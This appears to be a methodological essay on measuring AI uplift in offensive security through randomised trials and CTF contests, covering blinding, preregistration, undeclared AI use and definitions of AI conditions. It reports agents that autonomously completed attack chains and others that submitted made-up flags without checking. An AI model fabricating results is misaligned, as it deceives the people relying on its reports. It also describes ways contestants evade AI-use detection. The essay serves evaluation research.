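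Safeguards can also change during a study. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher on a cybersecurity study who saw a model refuse far more often after an update that left its name unchanged. Such a change affects the AI arm evenly if everyone uses the model in the same week, but if sessions are spread over several months, early and late participants receive different treatments. Researchers can ask the developer for a fixed version of the model, record the version each person used, and run the same test questions on the model every week to detect changes. Running both arms at the same time throughout the study also prevents an update from coinciding with a change in the mix of participants.

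### Who can be blinded

Blinding means hiding who is in which arm from people whose knowledge could affect the result. Participants in these trials can't be blinded, since they know whether they are talking to an AI. Those with the AI may persist because they expect it to help, and those without it may give up sooner because they feel disadvantaged. These expectancy effects may be one reason for RAND's onboarding uplift, which Aguirre and colleagues themselves attribute partly to motivation.

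The confidence that AI gives people is part of its effect in practice, but it confounds a study of how good the model's advice is. Paskov and colleagues advise researchers to decide which they mean to measure. Organisers can also ask participants in both arms at several points how much they expect AI to help. When Hong and colleagues did so, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it helped less.

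Researchers can blind participants when comparing an older and a newer model behind an identical chat window, although participants may guess which one they have from the quality of its answers. This trial measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, so it can't replace the human-only arm.

The people who run the study are easier to blind. In the biology trial, only two coordinators knew who was in which arm, and they had no part in the design, assessment or analysis. Participants submitted samples under codes, and the coordinators mixed samples from both arms before passing them on for testing. In a CTF, software checks the flags, so nobody's expectations can influence whether a solve counts. But people have to judge partial credit, written explanations and penetration test reports. The organiser should remove team names and arm labels before judging starts, though a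 report's style may still reveal that an AI wrote it. Analysts can develop their code on data that labels the arms A and B, and learn which is which only when the code is final.

The lottery should also be open to inspection. An independent statistician assigned the biology participants using public random numbers from NIST, the US standards agency, at times registered in advance, so anybody could check that the researchers had not redrawn until they liked the result. A contest organiser can do the same by publishing the list of registered teams, the assignment program and the time of the draw beforehand.

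### Why to preregister

Researchers preregister a study by filing its plan in a public, dated registry before they know the results. The plan names the main outcome, the participants to be included and the method of analysis. Without it, researchers who find no effect in one comparison can try others until one shows an effect, often without realising they are doing so.

A trial with three chains, two skill tiers and three outcomes (finishing, answering the first question and speed) has 18 comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. If AI had no effect at all and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 60%. Real outcomes overlap, so the exact figure would differ, but the risk remains. Naming one of the 18 as the main result in advance lets readers judge how much weight to give it.

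Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started work. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who was in which arm. They also changed some success thresholds. After the study had ended, they lowered the one for virus production fivefold, because the original had not allowed for limits in the materials they supplied. They still did not know who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one side.

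A preregistered trial can still include exploratory analysis. When the main outcome proved uninformative, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They label this analysis post hoc. They also found the AI arm ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, which resembles RAND's finding that AI helps people get started. The 21 steps are not separate confirmations, because if more people in one arm start a task, that arm will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

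Contest organisers can't publish their challenges beforehand, but they can register a cryptographic fingerprint of the challenge files. Anyone can later check it against the released files to confirm that nobody replaced a challenge after the results were known. Organisers should also specify in the plan how they will handle teams that drop out, break the rules or lose time to a technical fault.

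### The follow-up and the age of the result

Four of the RAND trial's researchers tried newer AI on the same challenges and published the results in June 2026, four weeks after the trial report. Sperisen and colleagues used the coding agent Claude Code with Anthropic's models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees for the whole set were less than $20. The operators used simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

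Luck or a slightly different group of people could not plausibly explain a change from almost no completions of the harder chains to completing every challenge. But the models were newer, and they now acted on the target instead of advising a person. The follow-up does not show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would help separate the two effects.

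Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. The prediction is reasonable, but they recruited no new participants to test it. The operators knew that every challenge had a solution, and a real novice might not notice that a process had hung. They accept that some non-technical users would find installation daunting. The follow-up also had no new human-only arm, so it gives no up-to-date figure for uplift. It is strong evidence of what an agent can do with very little help, but only indirect evidence of what novices would do with the agent.

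One model also used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired. It is also a reason to restore every target to its original state between attempts, because otherwise a later competitor may get credit for somebody else's work.

The speed of this change is a general problem for trials. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks would take human experts. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend too. RAND's participants used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the results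 came out at the end of May 2026. Over those nine months, the length would have more than doubled at the slower rate and roughly quadrupled at the faster one. These figures measure AI working alone, so they don't imply that uplift for people grew at the same pace.

The follow-up is also becoming outdated. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop the attacks. The test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

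A human trial can't keep up with this, because each repetition needs new participants who have not seen the challenges. Its headline should therefore give the date, the models and whether people used them as chatbots or agents. "Chatbots from August 2025 gave novices little measurable help with whole attack chains" will remain a fair summary of RAND's result. The broader claim that "AI gives novices little help" was out of date within weeks of publication. Organisers can rerun the old challenges with agents alone whenever an important model appears, as RAND did for less than $20. A sharp change in the agents' results would justify a new human trial. That trial would need harder tasks, since everyone with an agent might finish the old ones. Sperisen and colleagues also recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

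## How can organisers tell whether human-only teams used AI?

Teams randomly assigned to work without AI may still use a chatbot. If some do, the human-only arm no longer shows what teams achieve without AI, and the gap between the arms shrinks. The organiser of an online contest can't see players' screens and has to rely on what reaches the contest platform, mainly flags and their submission times. Six years of these records from picoCTF, the school contest behind the "Mod 26" challenge, contain strong signs of AI use but are not enough to count the teams that used it.

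### The picoCTF record

Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared the annual picoCTF contests from 2021 to 2026 in *Skill or Shortcut?*, a study for CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon University institute that runs the contest. The 2026 contest drew 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams. The change over those years was clearest among teams ranked 6 to 50, who were serious competitors just below the top.

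| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between ranks 1 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The top 50 teams all solved every challenge in 2026, so only speed separated them. Organisers have to address this ceiling effect when they choose challenges. The teams also had less time than most of their predecessors, because CyLab shortened the contest from 14 days to ten in 2025.

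The median time until somebody solved a hard challenge ranged from 40 to 340 minutes in the previous five contests, but fell to 5 minutes in 2026. This measures only the fastest team on each challenge, so a handful of teams with agents could have produced the drop. But the rest of the field also did better. The average solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%, and nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one, roughly twice the usual share.

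Kearns and colleagues consider three explanations other than AI. One is that the 2026 challenges may have been easier. They reply that the challenges were as complex as before and used types of vulnerability that had once taken days to solve. But they give no independent measure of difficulty, such as how long test players took without AI, so readers have to take their word for it.

Leaked flags might also explain the fast solves. Kearns and colleagues reply that leaks in earlier years produced late clusters of solves among lower-ranked teams, whereas the fast solves in 2026 began as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges and among the top-ranked teams. This is their most convincing reply, although it doesn't rule out some flag sharing later in the contest.

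The contest may instead have attracted stronger players. Kearns and colleagues argue that this would have raised everybody's results, whereas returning players did worse relative to the field. Among returning players whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. This argument is weak because percentile rank depends on how everyone else performs, so an influx of strong newcomers would push returning players down.

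AI is still the most likely main cause. The change was sudden and affected both experts and beginners. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by an experienced player, describes a similar break in other contests after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a few months before picoCTF 2026. But Kearns and colleagues inferred AI use from results rather than observing it. Their closest thing to direct evidence concerns a small group of participants, some of whom contacted CyLab to explain that their agents had found made-up flags on websites and submitted them without checking.

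The record isn't evidence of cheating either. picoCTF's *Competition Rules* (2025) put no limits on tools, although participants had to solve the problems themselves. An organiser therefore can't treat an open online contest as a human-only arm just because nobody declared using AI. Results from 2021 would not be a safe substitute, since the challenges, the players and the length of the contest have all changed.

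### What undeclared use does to an estimate

Suppose teams would solve 30% of the challenges without AI, and AI adds 20 percentage points for every team. If both arms follow the rules, the AI arm solves 50% and the gap is 20 points. Now suppose that 40% of the human-only teams secretly use AI. They solve 50% and the others 30%, so the human-only arm averages 38% and the gap falls to 12 points. In general,

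observed gap = uplift × (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the human-only arm).

An organiser who finds human-only teams that secretly used AI may want to remove them or count them in the AI arm. Either choice undoes the randomisation, because teams that break the rule may differ from teams that keep it. Suppose each arm has 100 teams and AI raises every team's solve rate by 20 percentage points. In the human-only arm, 40 strong teams secretly use AI and solve 65% of tasks instead of 45%, while the other 60 teams solve 20%. The AI arm has the same mix of teams and averages 50%. Removing the 40 secret users leaves a human-only average of 20% and a gap of 30 points. Moving them to the AI arm widens the gap to 34. Both gaps are well above the true effect of 20 points because they also reflect the strength of the teams that left. If the secret users had been weak teams, removing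 them would have made the gap too small.

It is safer to compare teams by assigned group, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis. Each team is counted in the group the lottery gave it, whatever it did afterwards. The difference here is 12 points, which is a fair estimate of the effect of assignment under the contest's actual conditions but underestimates what AI adds for a team that would otherwise have none.

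If the organiser knows how many human-only teams used AI, a simple correction recovers the larger figure:

12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20.

The 1 stands for full use in the AI arm. If only 90% of that arm had used its AI, the gap would have been 10 points and the divisor 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The answer would again be 20 points, and it would measure the effect of using AI rather than the effect of having access to it.

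The correction relies on several assumptions, including random assignment, so it can't be applied to NeuroGrid, where teams chose their side. Any secret AI use on NeuroGrid's human-only side would have narrowed the gap. The correction also needs an accurate estimate of the share of secret AI users. The corrected uplift is 16 points if the true share was 25%, but 27 points if it was 55%.

The correction also assumes that secret use helps as much as open use. A player who consults a chatbot on a phone under the desk may gain less than a team with agents and a good harness. If secret users gain only 10 points, the observed gap is 16 and the correction raises it to 27, well above the true gap of 20.

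Assignment must affect results only through the AI. Suppose supervisors watch the human-only teams closely and the AI teams hardly at all, and this makes the human-only teams nervous enough to lower their scores by 3 points. The observed gap then rises to 15 points and the corrected uplift to 25. Supervision should be the same in both arms, even though the AI teams are allowed to use AI.

Even when these assumptions hold, the 20-point estimate applies only to the teams that kept to their assignment. If AI would add 30 points for the 40% that broke the rule and 20 points for the others, the correction still gives 20, although the average for all teams is 24.

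The correction enlarges the margin of error along with the gap, so a gap of 12 points, give or take 10, becomes 20 points, give or take 17. Secret AI use shrinks the measured gap, and detecting the smaller gap as reliably as the full one takes nearly three times as many teams. It is therefore usually better to prevent secret use than to correct for it.

### What "no AI" means

An organiser has to decide what counts as AI use before counting the teams that used it. A player can use generative AI without opening a chatbot, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, code editors suggest whole functions, and extensions connect decompilers (programs that turn compiled software back into readable code) to language models.

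Contests differ in which uses of AI they prohibit. RITSEC CTF, a student contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology in April 2026, prohibited using AI to solve challenges "autonomously". Its organisers meant that players could ask a chatbot to explain a general technique but could not show it a challenge file or anything derived from one. A player who discussed a file with a chatbot step by step could think that this was not autonomous solving and was therefore allowed. Several participants complained in the CTFtime comments that the rules were vague. The complaint has some merit, but at least three accounts posted the same sentence, so the comments are a poor guide to how many players were confused.

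*Mission Protocol*, the rules of a small 2026 contest, allows players to ask AI for help with syntax but prohibits using it to write full exploit scripts "without understanding them". Two players could use AI in the same way and only the one who didn't understand the script would be breaking the rule, but an organiser can't observe understanding while the contest is running.

LakeCTF considered a partial limit for its 2026 final, such as allowing chatbots but not agents. It preferred a total ban because everyone can understand it, and because even a free chatbot may solve a challenge from pasted code. In a controlled comparison, a total ban also defines a single condition for the human-only teams. If those teams may ask AI conceptual questions, they become lightly AI-augmented, and the gap between them and the AI-augmented teams measures what more intensive use adds.

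A workable definition is that human-only teams may not use output from a generative model during the contest, whether the model runs online, on their own computer or inside another tool. What matters is what the tool does, not whether its maker advertises it as AI. The organiser should turn the definition into a list of permitted tools, with names, versions and settings. AUST's *Competition Rules* (2026), for a university contest in Lebanon, names five permitted tools, including the decompiler Ghidra, but ends the list with "etc." and so leaves teams to guess about the rest. A fuller list could settle the usual disputes like this:

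| Kind of tool | Permitted for human-only teams | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Ordinary web results, with AI summaries switched off | AI-written answers and follow-up chat |
| Code editor | Colouring, error checks and completion of known names | Code that a language model suggests |
| Decompiler | Its built-in conversion of compiled code | Extensions that ask a model to explain or rename code |
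| Web testing tool | Manual tests and scans that follow fixed rules | Tests or explanations that a model writes |
| Translation | One named service, for reading the challenge text | A chatbot |
| The team's own scripts | Scripts submitted to the organiser beforehand | Scripts that call a model |

The translation row follows LakeCTF, which exempts machine translation from its ban. Translation services may rely on language models, but without them the contest would partly measure players' English. The AI arm should have the same ordinary tools, so that the arms differ only in access to AI. Players who accidentally see an AI search summary should be able to report it without penalty, because punishing accidents encourages people to hide them.

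### Ways to enforce the rule

UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) describes an honour rule tried at UMassCTF, a student contest held from 10 to 12 April 2026. Teams could enter a regular division or an "Old Fashioned" one, with the same challenges and infrastructure. The Old Fashioned division banned agents that solve a challenge without meaningful human involvement, but it allowed chatbots for questions, scripts and debugging, so it was a chatbot arm rather than a human-only one. Old Fashioned teams could also enter their flags in the regular division to earn ranking points, so anyone comparing the divisions would have to avoid counting those teams twice.

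UMassCTF rejected monitoring software as invasive and relied on trust. It offered no prizes in the Old Fashioned division, to avoid rewarding cheats. An honour rule preserves players' privacy and leads to few false accusations, but the organiser learns nothing about who obeyed it. A controlled comparison also needs equal incentives on both sides. Organisers can provide these without rewarding cheats by paying every team the same fee for taking part. UMassCTF promised to publish its findings, but the UMass Cybersecurity Club's *Blogs and Writeups* listed no post about them by early June 2026.

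LakeCTF also relied on trust at its on-site final. EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts it, reports that 80 participants in ten teams competed for eight hours and that players welcomed the ban on AI. Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843, whereas the top scores at picoCTF were identical. This spread is encouraging for ranking teams, but it does not prove that they obeyed the ban. Scores can also spread out when the challenges are hard and teams use AI, or when only some teams secretly use it. LakeCTF acknowledges that players who bring their own computers could run a model on them.

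Trust may not be enough in a large contest. Apvrille (2026), who helps organise the contest Ph0wn, writes in *CTFs and AI* that players publicly claim they never use AI, or use it only for side questions, yet organisers see AI on players' screens. She suspects self-deception more than lying, because people like to believe that they did the hard part themselves.

RITSEC's organisers used solve times to police their ban on AI solving. They designed several challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but that a language model could solve almost instantly. One hid a simulated processor in a web page's style sheet, so a player had to recognise the processor, extract its program and work out what the program did. Many teams solved it within ten minutes. The organisers measured the time between each team's introductory flag and its solution, then looked more closely at the fast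 teams.

They also banned teams from holding back flags. Without that rule, a team that submitted several flags in a burst could claim to have found them earlier. But organisers cannot use the rule to detect a team that waits half an hour before submitting an AI's answer, because the team appears to have spent that time working. Timing checks therefore catch careless AI users more easily than careful ones, and they may make honest teams worry about solving too fast.

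A flagged team is more likely to be innocent when few teams break the rule. Suppose a check flags 60% of the teams that use AI and 5% of those that don't. In a field of 200 teams, 20 of which secretly use AI, it flags 12 of those 20 and nine honest teams, so nearly half of the flagged teams are innocent. Those nine are likely to be among the best human teams. RITSEC disqualified nobody on timing alone. Other organisers should do the same, and should also time the challenges beforehand with people known to be working without AI.

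Most of RITSEC's disqualifications came from players submitting flags that a language model had made up. A model that can't solve a challenge may still produce a plausible flag in the right format. Organisers can check for these without access to anyone's computer. A made-up flag is stronger evidence of AI use than speed, but organisers should still give the team a chance to respond, since people sometimes guess too.

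RITSEC asked suspected teams how they had solved a challenge. Honest teams usually answered with enthusiasm and opinions, while many others sent polished documents that looked AI-written. A written explanation is weak evidence either way, because a player may solve a challenge alone and use AI to tidy up the English, and Apvrille points out that a player can tell a model to add typing errors.

A live interview is harder to fake. The security company Fluid Attacks has a contest scheduled for September 2026 in which individuals choose between an AI-Prohibited and an AI-Permitted scoreboard. Its *Terms of engagement* require the top three on the AI-Prohibited scoreboard to attend a recorded interview the morning after they are notified, with the camera on and the whole screen visible. The rules also reserve $3,200 of the $4,000 in prizes for that scoreboard, the opposite of UMassCTF's approach.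 Interviews take time and intrude on privacy, and players who are shy or working in a second language may do badly. They also test only whether a player understands the solution, which the player could have learned from an AI after getting the flag. An organiser should interview a random sample from both arms, ask everyone the same questions, and delete the recordings on a stated date.

On-site supervision deters open use of AI, but Apvrille notes that it works only while somebody is looking. Blocking AI websites on the venue's network fails if a player connects through a phone. Supplied laptops without internet access block most ways of reaching AI, but they cost money, and players are less comfortable and work more slowly without their own setup. Removing internet access also removes web search, which changes the human-only condition. Organisers who want to keep search can collect phones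 at the door and supply laptops that reach only a limited set of websites.

Screen recordings and network logs can show what a player did, so they are the best protection against a false accusation, but they are also the most intrusive option. A recording of a personal computer may include private messages and passwords, and reading encrypted traffic means decrypting everything the player sends. A supplied laptop has little private material to capture. The organiser should obtain consent before the draw, record both arms, and let both practise on the laptops.

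Supplying laptops and logging their use is worth the trouble in a trial of about a hundred people, but impractical in an open online contest with thousands of entrants. In an open contest, the organiser can set a clear rule on AI use, interview randomly chosen teams, and accept that some secret use will remain.

### What RITSEC's bans can and cannot tell

About 800 teams competed at RITSEC, and the organisers disqualified a little over a hundred for using AI. CTFtime (2026) lists 663 teams on the final scoreboard. The organisers focused on the top of the scoreboard, so the share they caught, about 13%, probably understates AI use across the whole field. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams in CTFtime's global standings, 36 entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of those (78%). Ban counts therefore can't be used to correct the measured uplift, since applying these two shares to the earlier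 example would turn a 12-point gap into either 14 or 54 points.

About 20 teams appealed and one won, so at least one accusation was false. Others may have been too, since the organisers who imposed the bans also judged the appeals. Trial organisers should have someone else judge appeals.

BYUCTF, another AI-free contest, had similar trouble in 2026. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), a post by one of its organisers, reports that AI use was often hard to prove. Some of the 65 bans were for other offences, such as opening a second account to get more guesses, so the total isn't a count of AI users. Most of the banned teams were banned because of a single member. RITSEC's organisers also found teams in which a few members had used AI and lied to the others about it. A captain's declaration that the team used no AI is therefore weak evidence, even if the captain is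 honest.

Checking only the top-scoring teams for AI use would also bias a comparison. If the organiser removes high-scoring teams from the human-only arm, that arm's average falls and AI looks more useful. A disqualified team can lose its prize and public rank, but the analysis should still count it in its assigned arm.

### An anonymous survey after the event

An anonymous survey can estimate secret AI use without relying on catching anyone, provided it comes after the prizes are final and carries no penalties. It should go to every member of both arms and ask about specific actions, such as pasting part of a challenge into a model or accepting a model's code suggestion, because people may interpret "Did you use AI?" differently.

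A survey needs separate questions about whether teams used AI and whether it helped. On Ph0wn's feedback form, one team reported that AI had solved a certain challenge entirely automatically, while three others said it had not helped at all. A contest can also ask players to declare AI use with each flag they submit, as NorthSec did in 2026 according to Apvrille. Players then answer while they still remember, but their names are attached, so the anonymous survey is still necessary.

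People may still not trust a promise of anonymity, so organisers can have each person toss a coin in private before answering whether they used AI. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer truthfully. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person used AI. If 70% answer "yes", about 50 points come from people who got heads. The other 20 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of that half used AI, and the same share can be estimated for all respondents.

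The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 200 solo players answering, the share would be 40%, give or take about 13 points, and the corrected uplift in the earlier example could be from about 16 to 26 points even if the 12-point gap were exact. In a team contest, the organiser also has to convert individual answers into a share of teams. Each member can state the team's size and whether anyone on it used AI, and the organiser can weight answers by team size, so that each answer from a team of five counts a fifth as much as a solo player's.

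People who secretly used AI may be the least likely to reply, so the organiser should publish the response rate and calculate the correction for several plausible shares of secret users. The comparison by assigned group should remain the main result because it doesn't depend on participants being honest about their AI use.

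## What should AI-augmented teams be given, and how much should their humans do?

A rule that teams "may use AI" covers both a student with a free chatbot and a professional running six agents at once, so the AI-augmented arm needs as exact a definition as the human-only arm. The organiser has to decide what the teams receive, how much they may spend and what their human members may do, and publish those decisions with the results.

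### A published list for the AI condition

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for stating a trial's result, in which researchers name the participants, the "AI access condition", the effect and the alternative. If they describe the condition only as "access to AI", nobody can repeat the trial. For an offensive security contest, the description should cover at least these items:

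| Item | What to fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, and whether its safeguards are on |
| Harness | Name, version, standing instructions and any documents loaded into it |
| Tools and machine | Installed programs, administrator rights, screen access, processors and memory |
| Internet access | Which sites people and agents can reach, and whether they may read published solutions |
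| Spending limit | Amount per team, and whether the team can move money between challenges |
| Attempts and parallel runs | How often a team may start again, and how many agents it may run at once |
| Training | Length and content, for both arms |
| Permitted human actions | What people may tell the agent, and what they may do themselves |

The organiser can supply one setup or let teams bring their own. Teams' own tools are more realistic, but the result for the AI arm then averages over many different treatments. In the 2025 contest that Xi and colleagues analysed, the teams that worked with a model by conversation used seven families of models and coding tools, and some teams used several. A supplied setup suits a randomised trial better, because a team assigned to the AI arm without an agent of its own would otherwise have to build one in a hurry. Players who have spent months with other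 tools may do worse than usual with the supplied setup, so they need time to practise.

### A live contest with a supplied chatbot

Tang and colleagues, researchers from IBM and William & Mary, a US university, studied a 24-hour contest on the university's campus. It used 17 challenges written for the event. Of the 95 entrants, 41 volunteered for the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a CTF.

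Each volunteer watched a two-minute training video and received an account on CTFriend, a chatbot that the researchers had built. It offered three models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5), tools, and a searchable library of security documents. The volunteers still submitted the flags themselves. The server recorded 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

Before the contest, 80% of the volunteers expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine solutions with it. But they most often delegated, pasting in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs, compared with an average of 16% across joint refinement, asking the AI to check an answer, and rejecting its suggestions.

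Most players had also said they wanted to understand a command before running it, yet they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands and code the AI suggested. The true share may be higher, because a player who ignored a bad command would have left no rejection in the log. But the median time between a suggested command and the player's message reporting its output was 23 seconds, which left little time for checking.

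As the contest went on, weaker teams gave the AI larger tasks. The best teams delegated whole challenges early on, presumably to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder ones into smaller tasks.

Volunteers with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear from the logs, compared with 27% for less experienced volunteers. Some beginners worked on several challenges in one conversation, although they had been trained not to. Longer training might therefore have produced better results, but the experienced users may also have differed in other ways. In a controlled comparison, the human-only arm should get training of the same length, covering the platform and ordinary tools but not AI.

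One researcher classified all the conversations, then recoded 50 of them three weeks later with a positive agreement of 0.74. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this measures the coder's consistency, not whether the labels were right.

### The agents' score and what it leaves out

The researchers also ran four agents with the same three models on the 17 challenges. One was a proprietary agent that had done well in NeuroGrid, one was Claude Code, and two were research agents built for CTFs. The table gives the number of challenges that each combination solved:

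| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and cost about $95 in model fees. The volunteers on those teams had the CTFriend chatbot, so this was not a comparison with human-only teams. The study also had no randomly assigned arm without AI, so it can't show how much the chatbot helped.

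Tang and colleagues conclude that poor human prompting often limited the teams' results more than the models' reasoning did. The logs make this plausible, especially for beginners. But the comparison with agents can't establish it, because besides working without human prompts, the agents could run commands on their own machines and try each challenge up to three times. To test whether people hold the AI back, the organiser would have to give people and the agent-only arm the same harness.

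If each attempt at a challenge has an independent 30% chance of success, allowing three attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 66%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but three attempts still give some advantage. For Claude Code, the researchers also tried six versions of the prompt and reported the best one. Choosing the best of six after seeing the scores favours a prompt that did well partly by chance on those challenges. An organiser should choose the prompt using practice challenges and keep it unchanged for the comparison.

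Human teams can start again too, but each new start uses up contest time. Agents should likewise be free to restart any number of times, as long as all attempts count towards one time limit and one budget.

The proprietary agent also ran on a larger machine, a server with 64 processor cores and 756 gigabytes of memory, while Claude Code had eight cores and 7.4 gigabytes. Most challenges probably didn't need the larger machine, but the gap between the two agents is not due to their harnesses alone.

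### Equal time or equal cost

Tang and colleagues report that the best agent needed about four hours, a fifth of the human teams' time. However, the two times measure different things. The agent's time is the sum of its running times across the challenges. The human teams' clock ran continuously for 24 hours, including meals and sleep, and several members could work at once.

The four-hour figure also seems to leave out much of the agent's unsuccessful work, probably because it ends at the last solve. The published average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours over all 17 challenges. The fees for the same 17 add up to about $95, so the cost does include the failures.

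An organiser should record both the elapsed time and the total hours worked by people and by agents for every team. Three people working together for eight hours use 24 person-hours, and six agents running in parallel for four hours use 24 agent-hours. Both measures matter because an attacker may have to finish before anyone notices, and the cost depends on the total hours.

If both teams get equal time, the AI-augmented team still has more resources because it also gets a model that costs money to run. Suppose three testers who each earn $60 an hour work for eight hours, at a cost of $1,440. With $240 in model fees, the AI-augmented team costs $1,680. For the same money, each member of the human-only team could work another 80 minutes. Suppose also that AI-augmented teams solve 50% of the challenges in eight hours, while human-only teams solve 40% in eight hours and 44% with the extra time.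 The gap is then 10 percentage points at equal time and 6 at equal cost.

An equal-time comparison suits a study of uplift, while a manager choosing between AI and more staff needs a comparison at equal cost. One contest can provide both if every team plays for nine hours and 20 minutes and the organiser records scores and spending throughout. The equal-time result compares both arms' scores at eight hours. The equal-cost result compares the AI arm's score at eight hours with the human-only arm's final score, provided the AI teams have spent about $240 each by the eight-hour mark. Both arms should know the full length from the start, because teams pace themselves. Volunteers are unpaid, so the organiser has to state the wage assumed in the cost comparison.

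The $95 in model fees excludes the server and the work of the agent's developers. At $60 an hour, the 500 hours that one AI vs Human team spent on its agent would come to $30,000. The organiser should report development costs separately, because whether to include them depends on how often the buyer will use the agent.

A single budget for the whole contest would treat agents and human teams more alike than a spending limit on each attempt. In the William & Mary study, agents using Sonnet 4.5 could spend $3 on their first attempt at a challenge, $5 on the second and $10 on the third. They could not save money on an easy challenge to use on a hard one, as a human team can with its time. If the organiser records the spending at each solve, readers can see roughly how a smaller budget would have changed the result.

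### Autonomy levels and the rule about logs

Xi and colleagues' contest at CSAW defined three levels of autonomy, based on how much of the work the AI directs. At the "human in the loop" level, people talk to a model, run the tools and decide with it what to try. At the "autonomous" level, the agent plans and runs commands. People may start, stop or watch it, but may not edit its prompts or issue commands during a run. "Hybrid" teams combine the two and must document where control passes between person and agent.

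You can't tell from a correct flag which of these happened, so a solve counted only if the team also submitted a traceable log. The log had to include the complete exchange with the model for conversations, or the code and an unaltered record of actions and outputs for agents. Reviewers checked that the flag followed from the recorded steps.

The rule caught two kinds of problem. In one cryptography submission, the script performed several correct steps but then printed a hard-coded flag, so nobody could tell where the flag had come from. In a supposedly autonomous run, a person had named the vulnerabilities and explained how to exploit them. The reviewers rejected eight submissions over two years. They had particular reason to be careful because the challenge files given to teams in the main 2025 contest included the correct flags. A controlled comparison should keep flags on the organiser's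 server.

If only the AI arm has to provide logs for its solves to count, it will lose some genuine solves because of missing files, and AI will look less useful than it is. The organiser should count every valid flag in the main result for both arms and use the logs to find out how the teams got them. A second analysis can exclude unexplained solves if both arms have submitted comparable records.

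The main 2025 contest had 16 challenges. The number of teams that solved each one gives these solve rates by level:

| Category | Human in the loop (17 teams) | Autonomous (2 teams) | Hybrid (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 38% | 63% | 75% |
| Web | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Binary exploitation | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Miscellaneous | 18% | 50% | 100% |
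| All 16 challenges | 20% | 34% | 48% |

These figures differ in two places from the summaries by Xi and colleagues, who report 60% for hybrid teams in cryptography and an average of 2.7 solves for human-in-the-loop teams. Their counts for individual challenges imply 75% and 3.2. The order of the three levels is the same either way.

Teams chose their own level of autonomy and could change it for each challenge, so a team could use its agent where the agent was likely to do well. The scoring rules offered extra credit for autonomous approaches, which gave capable programmers a reason to choose one. The comparison also includes only the 22 of 38 participating teams that had at least one valid solve. This excludes any team whose agent solved nothing, which raises the average for agents.

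The table is therefore weak evidence about whether more autonomy causes more solves. Xi and colleagues plan to test this by having the same teams work both ways. In such a comparison, the organiser should randomly choose which challenges each team attempts by conversation and which it gives to an agent.

Even within the human-in-the-loop level, people behaved very differently. A language model judge classified 29 of 48 such conversations as dependent on the AI, with an average of about two rounds of messages, and seven as collaborative, with an average of about ten. Two human reviewers agreed with the model on 12 of the 15 conversations they checked, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the level clearly included both people who pasted in a question and people who steered the whole attack.

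### What "human oversight" meant in NeuroGrid

One of the most detailed accounts of human oversight in NeuroGrid comes from 0ca, whose agent finished fifth. The operator reports that the agent captured 38 of 45 flags "without any manual intervention" and that humans solved no challenges by hand. The operator launched runs, noticed when Claude Code or Codex had stopped, and prompted them to try new approaches when they gave up.

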